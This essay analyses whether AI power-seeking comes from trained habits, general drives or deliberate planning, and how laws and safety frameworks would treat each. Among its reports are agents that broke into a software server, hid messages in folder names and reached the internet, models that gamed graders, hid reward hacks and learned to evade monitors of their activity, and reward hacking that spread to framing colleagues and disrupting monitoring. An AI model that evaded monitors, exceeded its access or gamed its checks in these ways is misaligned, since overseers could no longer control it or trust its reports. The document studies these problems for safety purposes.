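Training can also create habits of not seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a version of his electrical-grid system that plans carefully to supply only one town but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training would presumably penalise any power-seeking that people could see, and it might also discourage the thoughts that lead to it. But he suspects such a system would be hard to create, because its model of the world would include the fact that extra computers could help, and its planning would have to ignore that fact every time. People may seem to have a similar habit of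 not considering murder, but murder rarely serves their purposes, and Carlsmith expects them to consider it much more often when it does.

We can estimate what such a counter-habit would require from the example of the model that could go out of bounds on broken tasks. If a fifth of its tasks are broken, going out of bounds raises its average reward by 0.32 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.044. If trainers subtract 1 point whenever they catch it, training favours staying within bounds as long as they catch more than 4.4% of attempts. That threshold is encouragingly low, but it assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be caught. If the model can recognise unmonitored machines, it may keep going out of bounds on those while learning restraint on the rest.

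Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that the most important motivations for AI safety are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue, and that these concern actions more than long-term results. They need not resemble human scruples. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use, and an AI's strange learned drives might be too. But he warns that a system with long-term aims could find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover, and that it "seems extremely dangerous" to depend on alien drives to restrain AI systems smarter than people.

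Learned restraint may also fail in new situations, for the same reason the habit agent does. An agent that has learned not to open files marked "confidential" may open an unmarked file with the same contents. If we expect habits of taking resources to be narrow, we should be cautious about relying on habits of refusing resources.

### Why varied training might produce broader motives

Alex Mallen argued for expecting broader motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). The model concerns cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. Like a shard, a pattern gains influence when training strengthens it because of the behaviour it causes. A researcher predicts which patterns will shape a system's behaviour after release by diagramming what its actions cause during training, then identifying the patterns that would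 lead to the actions that do most to preserve them.

In Mallen's simplified diagram, three kinds of system do equally well. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at something else closely tied to being selected. A schemer has a longer-term goal and wants influence after release to achieve it. A kludge is a collection of motives that together earn high reward, some of which may be just routines for particular contexts. The habit agent's rule could be part of a kludge.

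A system that relies on a kludge of narrow routines does badly on new kinds of task, because none of the routines fits them. If the system has learned what would earn reward there, a more general motive can lead it to use that knowledge and choose a better action, and training will strengthen that motive. Mallen compares this to language models, which learn general patterns of text because those patterns help them predict many passages.

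The need for speed and a limited variety of tasks both favour narrower motives. Acting on a habit is quicker than working out what to do. If developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, a separate motive for each may be enough.

A calculation with the three job-running agents shows the trade-off between deciding quickly and handling varied jobs. It assumes that extra machines raise the success rate by 20 percentage points on half of all jobs and lower it by 10 points on the other half, because waiting for the machines delays those jobs. The habit agent has learned the right response to each familiar kind of job but reserves no extra machines on unfamiliar ones. The drive agent always reserves them. The planning agent always works out the right response, but the time this takes lowers its success rate by one point on every job. The table shows the average change in success rate,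 in percentage points, compared with never reserving extra machines.

| Agent | Familiar jobs | Unfamiliar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Habit agent | +10 | 0 |
| Drive agent | +5 | +5 |
| Planning agent | +9 | +9 |

The habit agent earns the most reward if fewer than one job in ten is unfamiliar, and the planning agent earns the most otherwise. The drive agent never comes first, though it overtakes the habit agent when more than half the jobs are unfamiliar. This agrees with Mallen's observation that a motive to gather resources isn't the best possible motive on its own, even where gathering resources leads to reward. The drive agent would need another motive to make it stop when the machines don't help.

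Jobs become familiar with practice, so training has to keep supplying new kinds of jobs for the planning agent to keep its advantage. The agent that would earn the most reward may also never develop. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without using some forms of reward hacking that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them.

A habit can also become very broad without turning into planning. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* considers training tasks in which nobody plays the user. On these tasks, a model can sometimes earn reward by continuing to try, but never by stopping to report that it is stuck. After enough of them, it could learn the rule "never stop, no matter what". This rule doesn't mention power, but an agent that follows it may look for extra access whenever ordinary methods fail, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

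### Reward hacking that spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which describes an experiment where a rewarded habit seemed to spread widely. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents describing them, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where these methods worked. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. One effective remedy was to change the training instructions so that they no longer conflicted with the cheating. The rewarded actions could stay the same, so how the model interpreted them must have affected how far the misconduct spread.

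Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used the same two ways of introducing the cheats, and in some runs combined them by accident. There were about 70,000 invented documents. One cheat ended the program with a success signal before any tests ran. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in six of the runs, both on average across six tests and separately for two of those tests.

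| Model and how it learned of the cheats | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b, instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, both | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20b, both | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |

The misconduct spread unevenly. The model that framed a colleague in 71% of cases disrupted monitoring in only 3%. Cheating may not have caused all the misconduct. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misconduct before reinforcement learning began. Olmo 7B also became slightly more prone to misconduct when given the same training with the cheats disabled.

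Mallen's argument about selection doesn't easily explain these results, because framing a colleague never earned reward in training. Rewarding the cheats more likely strengthened something the model already associated with cheating. Anthropic describes a language model as an actor or author that can simulate many characters, including the assistant. If a model associates cheating with an untrustworthy character, rewarding it for cheating could also make it act like that character in other ways.

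Yudelson and Ivanov's two models, which were not trained on the invented documents, scored close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic experiment. But both became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate examples of insecure code, so narrow training could have broad effects on them. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious persona.

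These experiments are good evidence that a rewarded habit can affect unrelated behaviour, but much weaker evidence about power. Reserving spare machines looks more like caution than cheating, so a model may not associate it with a bad character. To find out whether the habit spreads, researchers would have to reward a model for reserving spare machines, then see whether it also takes passwords and budgets when offered them.

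### When a model explains its own habit

The UK experiment suggests that reasoning may help a habit spread. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under this penalty, models learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the cheat and misbehaved more in other tests. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats without mentioning it may be relying more on memorised responses.

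A reason can apply where a habit's usual cue is absent. Suppose the job-running agent begins to write that it is reserving extra machines to protect its user's work from interruptions. The same reason would support making backups, asking for a larger budget or keeping an administrator's password. If this reasoning contributes to the reservation, training can strengthen the reasoning along with the habit. Turner's imagined AI, which copies itself to another cluster as a precaution, reasons this way. But if the agent first decides to reserve the machines and then adds an explanation, the explanation has no effect on the action.

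Training could also change a model's beliefs instead of its desires. In a footnote, Mallen considers an aligned AI that earns less reward because it won't write a faulty test's expected answers into its code. Training might teach the AI that the developers want it to write them in. Similarly, the job-running agent could come to believe that the company wants it to keep spare machines. It would then stop when the operators convinced it otherwise, whereas an agent that wanted the machines for itself might not.

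*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) gives examples of recent models explaining their choices in terms of training. In one training task, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the grader would still accept it. It reasoned that training would punish the honest answer relative to the published one. In such cases, Fable sometimes chooses the higher-scoring answer and gives an elaborate justification. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, used similar reasoning to support good behaviour. It worried that "dishonest hacks could poison training data" and wrote that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown.

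A model's explanations could therefore extend a habit of restraint as well as a habit of taking things. These are selected examples, though, and they don't show how common such reasoning is or whether it leads to a lasting goal. A commenter on Mallen's essay notes that the behavioural selection model omits reflection, and expects reflection to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Mallen has since agreed that it might be the dominant influence.

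Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how an ambitious goal might spread from one copy of an AI to others. The first copy might acquire the goal by chance, from an unusually ambitious task, or by reflecting on what to do once there is no more reward to earn. If the copies share a memory or a long working context, what the first copy writes there could influence the others. The original habit would then matter mainly because it gave the first copy something to reflect on.

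### Power gathered without a plan

Without any such goal, a habit can gather a lot of power mainly by being common. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 copies of the habit agent, and each reserves 12 machines for work that needs 10. Together they hold 20,000 spare machines. This is a serious waste, but the copies don't coordinate and can't use one another's machines, so no one gains the power of 20,000 machines. That could change if an intruder or another AI learned to direct the copies. Redwood Research warns that fitness-seeking systems may be easy to recruit because so little satisfies them.

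Competition can also spread a habit. Suppose agents that take extra machines do 1% of an industry's work and succeed on 90% of jobs, while other agents succeed on 70%. Each month, companies adjust each agent's share of the work in proportion to its success rate. The ratio of work done by the resource-taking agents to work done by the others then rises by about 29% a month. After 19 months, the resource-taking agents do more than half of the work, without having changed their behaviour.

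People may also hand control to AI systems. In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano describes a world that increasingly pursues whatever AI systems can measure and optimise, until people can no longer steer it well. He separately warns that training may produce systems that seek influence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces much of that work, people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to take it.

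In the job-running example, managers might stop reading the agent's requests because they are usually reasonable, then let it set the computing budget. The habit agent wouldn't resist if they took the budget back. But if nobody else still knew how to run the jobs, taking it back could be so expensive that the managers left it with the agent. How much power builds up this way depends more on how willing people are to delegate than on anything inside the agent.

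### Attempts with no chance of success

Even a small amount of power can be dangerous if an agent uses it badly. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, notes that the usual accounts of AI takeover involve an AI with a plausible chance of success. He argues that reinforcement learning, or the character a model adopts, could make the model tend to seek power whether or not power is useful. The same model might be very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a break-in would help a larger plan. It could then succeed at a dangerous action as part of a plan that could never work.

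The administrator's password shows why this is a problem for deterrence. The planning agent expected to gain 40q − 30 jobs from using it, where q was its chance of escaping notice. Suppose the true chance is 10%, but the agent believes it is 90%. It uses the password expecting to gain 6 jobs, but on average it will lose 26. Closer monitoring deters only an agent that notices the monitoring and judges the risk correctly. Taylor therefore recommends paying more attention to limiting the actions available to AI systems. Such limits would also restrain the drive agent, which ignores the odds.

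Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from AI systems that seek power rationally. He supports the argument with three imagined scenarios, which show how such an attack could happen but not how likely it is. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial precedent. Skilled agents attacked another company for information they did not need, but they were trying to get a passing score.

Others doubt that general arguments can predict power-seeking. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, criticises the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Arepo thinks the claim may be too unclear to yield real predictions, and that even on its best interpretation it predicts AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also objects to using the claim to explain the Hugging Face attack. Thorstad likewise finds that none of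 the leading defences of the claim establishes a version strong enough to support fears that AI will disempower humanity.

These criticisms don't affect the basic argument about habits, which is about what training rewards, not what is useful for most goals. But they do affect Mallen's expectation that schemers will seek power after release, which depends on power being useful for almost any long-term goal. Arepo's complaint about unclear concepts also partly applies to the behavioural selection model. Mallen acknowledges that the model's definition of a motivation can fit any behaviour, just as reward functions can.

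The claim that varied training broadens habits is easier to test. Researchers could train one model on a few kinds of task and another on many, reward both for taking extra resources when they help, and compare how much each model takes on new tasks where extra resources are useless. The nearest existing evidence gives the claim only limited support. Yudelson and Ivanov designed some of their training tasks to encourage a broad range of cheating, but the cheating spread less than they expected.

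## What the definition changes in law, safety testing and training

Two US states have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, and neither law mentions power-seeking when it defines an incident. A company whose agent hoards machines therefore doesn't need to define the term before deciding whether to file a report. Whether the agent acts from habit or motive matters more in safety testing, and most when the company tries to change the agent's behaviour.

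### Laws about conduct

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's parameters that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed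 to provoke it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's definitions, lists the same four kinds.

A habit with no motive could qualify if it did enough harm. If the habit agent reserved so many machines that a hospital's systems stopped and a patient was injured, the company would have to decide whether it had lost control of the agent. Neither law defines loss of control. If staff could have switched the agent off at any time, the company could reasonably argue that it never lost control, whatever the agent's reason for reserving the machines.

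Motive still matters in two other parts of the definition. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in certain ways, including cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. But theft normally requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property. If an agent moved money out of habit, a court would have to decide whether to imagine a person who intended to take it.

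The deception clause raises a similar problem, since "to subvert" suggests a purpose. OpenAI says that in June 2026 an agent in a cybersecurity test sent a forged administrator's pass to an internal software server, which wrongly issued a valid one. A forged pass looks like a deceptive technique whatever the agent's motive. Lawyers could still dispute whether the test was designed to provoke such behaviour and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

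The reporting deadlines are a practical reason to judge by conduct. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both laws shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report must give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to explain why the model acted as it did. After weeks of investigation, OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the agents' motive in the Hugging Face attack, so a law that depended on motive would often leave companies unable to report in time.

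The laws miss one danger from learned habits, which is that many agents could each acquire a little power. Under these laws, a catastrophic risk must arise from a single incident, so 10,000 agents that each keep a few spare machines would not create one, however many machines they held in total.

### Frameworks about reasoning

Google's rules for its own models depend more on what a model can work out. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a Stealth and Situational Awareness threshold for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches the threshold if this reasoning lets it discover and use details of its surroundings, and get around basic oversight, well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

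The planning agent could reach this level, but only if it reasoned much better than it needs to in order to reserve machines. The habit agent and the drive agent could not, because neither works out how to get around anything. The framework treats a model below all its levels as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. An agent that only accumulates access would therefore pass.

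The threshold measures ability, so a model can reach it without wanting power. A large language model that reserves machines out of habit may reach it because it can plan on other tasks. Google then reviews the risk periodically and can consider the model's tendencies and past incidents, so the habit could matter in those reviews.

A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the new level in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but calls its definition vague. It isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. Earlier versions treated misalignment as an exploratory topic, so the new level is at least a firmer commitment.

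Researchers at the company had already developed tests for these abilities. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the tests as a way to rule out harm from scheming, which they define as "knowingly and covertly" pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A poor score is good evidence that a model can't scheme but little evidence about its habits, since a system can learn to behave differently under observation without knowing it, as the digital organisms described by Ngo and colleagues did.

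Google assesses behavior as well as ability. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses loss of control against the framework's ability levels, and separately assesses cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task without doing what its designers wanted). The behavioral assessments could detect a hoarding habit that the levels miss.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, falls between the two approaches. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as an outcome, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But it also lists ways this might happen, including deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking behaviour. METR (2025) drew mainly on the code's safety chapter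 for a template that companies can adapt into their own framework.

The definition could change what a company assesses. If power-seeking is defined by conduct, a company that finds a hoarding habit in its AI has found one of the listed sources of risk and should assess where it could lead. If power-seeking is defined by planning, the company could leave the habit out of that assessment, but it would still have to consider whether people might lose control in some other way.

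The table shows how each rule would apply to the three job-running agents, assuming each runs on a model large enough to fall under the rule.

| Rule | Habit agent | Drive agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, incidents involving harm | Only if serious harm follows | Only if serious harm follows | Only if serious harm follows |
| SB 53 and RAISE, deception of the developer | No | Unlikely, since it doesn't plan to deceive | Yes, if it deceives the developer and catastrophic risk rises |
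| Google DeepMind's reasoning level | No | No | Yes, if it reasons well enough to evade oversight |
| EU code, loss of control | Unlikely, unless people come to depend on it | Possible, if it collects enough permissions | Possible, especially with long-term goals |

The drive agent is the most awkward case because it could gather administrator passwords for months without injuring or deceiving anyone, or showing any skill at planning. Only the EU code gives a company much reason to examine such an agent before something goes wrong.

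### Why reward for actions can't identify a motive

Turner noted in 2024 that rewarding an agent for taking resources could strengthen either a wish to finish the user's job or a wish for power itself. This problem arises whether developers reward results, such as code that passes its tests, or the agent's approach, such as code that looks well written. Developers can't solve it by penalising every acquisition, because they want the agent to gather resources when the user's task calls for it.

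The one-number agent can illustrate the problem if it has two motives. Suppose its log-odds of reserving extra machines are

−2.2 + u + v

where u is the influence of wanting machines for the job and v is the influence of wanting them for itself. Both start at zero and are active on every training job, so each update changes them equally. When the agent reserves extra machines on 90% of jobs, u and v have both reached 2.2.

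Suppose a job ends and the agent can return its machines or keep them. Only v favours keeping them, so the log-odds of keeping them are −2.2 + 2.2 = 0, and the agent keeps them half the time. If training had strengthened only u, the agent would have the same training record but would keep the machines 10% of the time.

Turner proposed computational supervision, which is feedback that depends on the network's internal activations. If trainers could find v and hold it at zero, u would have to supply the whole increase, and the agent would keep the machines only 10% of the time after a job. The feedback would have to act on v itself. Subtracting a point of reward whenever v was active wouldn't change the average push, because v is active whether or not the agent reserves machines, so both choices would lose a point.

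Ordinary rewards can sometimes distinguish the motives too, if trainers create situations where the motives lead to different actions. They could penalise the agent for keeping machines after its job ends, which would reduce v and leave u unchanged. This should work on the drive agent, at least for machines. The penalty is less reliable for a planner with long-term goals, which might return the machines during training because it predicted that trainers would otherwise correct it. Turner's proposal is therefore most useful for agents whose behaviour reveals least about their motives.

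Later research offers some support for the general approach. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which Turner co-wrote, describes a way to confine chosen training updates to chosen parts of a network. In a simple game, the method kept different behaviours in different parts of the network, even though the researchers could judge only some of the agent's attempts. This shows that trainers can influence where a network stores a behaviour, but the researchers decided in advance which behaviours to separate. Nobody has yet used such a method to separate a desire for power from a willingness to gather resources for a user.

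Training against a detector may also teach the network to evade it. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner rewarded language models for evading monitors that read their internal activity. The models learned to evade monitors that judged each word separately, but were much less successful against monitors that considered the whole response. Something similar happened with written reasoning in the Google training run where a model stopped mentioning its reward hacks. A detector for power-seeking motives would need checks that played no part in training.

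### Matching the remedy to the cause

The simplest remedy for a habit is to stop rewarding it. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for going out of bounds, and its account of the Hugging Face incident shows how a faulty task can start such behaviour. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into Artifactory, a server that supplied software to the agents, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar task left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. Supplying the files would have removed the reason for both the attempted break-in and the note.

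Limiting access can make this problem worse. In the earlier example of broken tasks, going out of bounds brought an average advantage of 0.32f − 0.02, where f is the share of broken tasks. With 5% of tasks broken, the advantage is −0.004, so training discourages going out of bounds. If new restrictions break another 5% of tasks, the advantage rises to +0.012, and training encourages the behaviour that the restrictions were meant to prevent. Developers who restrict access during training therefore need to check which tasks the agent can still complete.

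Trainers can also reward an agent for stopping to report a problem. In the same example, going out of bounds succeeds on 30% of broken tasks, so a reward of 0.4 would make stopping the better choice. But the agent would then also give up on a difficult task it had a 35% chance of completing honestly. To avoid this, they could include some tasks they know are impossible and reward reports only on those. The agent would then have to learn to tell impossible tasks from hard ones, which is useful in itself.

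Both remedies could fail against an agent that wants access for itself. It could report every broken task, collect the reward and still take a password when it saw a safe opportunity. Repairing the tasks would make its intended work easier but wouldn't weaken its reason to want the password.

Narrower access rights work against the habit agent and the drive agent because neither looks for another route. They may not be enough against a planner, as the events of July show. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the Artifactory server. It shut the server down, removed the agents' shared password from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began passing messages in folder names instead of in files, and on 9 July one of them used other weaknesses in Artifactory to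 reach the internet.

A fixed habit of leaving files would have stopped working. But habit may have helped the agents find the new method, since OpenAI notes that they had trained while the earlier message board was available. Blocking the first method didn't address the agents' habit of communicating or their ability to plan new ways to communicate.

Correcting the action directly can also mislead developers about what they have fixed. The agent described earlier handles ten kinds of job, with one number for each kind and a shared number for control. A second agent has ten separate habits and no shared number. Both take extra resources on 90% of familiar jobs. Trainers then penalise this on one kind of job until the rate there falls to 10%. In the first agent, half of the correction changes the shared number and half changes the number for that kind of job.

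| Kind of job | Ten separate habits | Shared drive for control |
|---|---|---|
| The kind that trainers corrected | 10% | 10% |
| The nine other familiar kinds | 90% | 50% |
| A kind the agent has never seen | 10% | 40% |

If the trainers checked only the jobs they had corrected, both agents would appear fixed. The agent with separate habits needs nine more corrections, one for each remaining kind of job. The agent with a drive has improved everywhere, but it still takes resources on many unfamiliar jobs, so trainers would have to keep testing it on new ones. A planner might show a low rate in every row as long as it expected someone to check.

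Remedies designed to change an AI's motives can fail to change its habits. A warning or an explanation can change the planning agent's behavior but not the habit agent's. If developers responded to the habit agent's persistence with more monitoring and stronger warnings, they would put a lot of effort into a problem that a few hundred training updates could fix.

Google's framework lists several possible safeguards (monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what a model can do) but doesn't tie each one to a cause. Combining them makes sense when a company doesn't know which kind of agent it has. The company can limit access first, because that restrains all three kinds at least for a while. It can then test the agent in an isolated copy of the system that contains an unfamiliar way around the limit. If the agent uses that route to get machines it needs for a job, it is probably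 doing more than repeating a habit, and the company should not rely on access limits alone to contain it.
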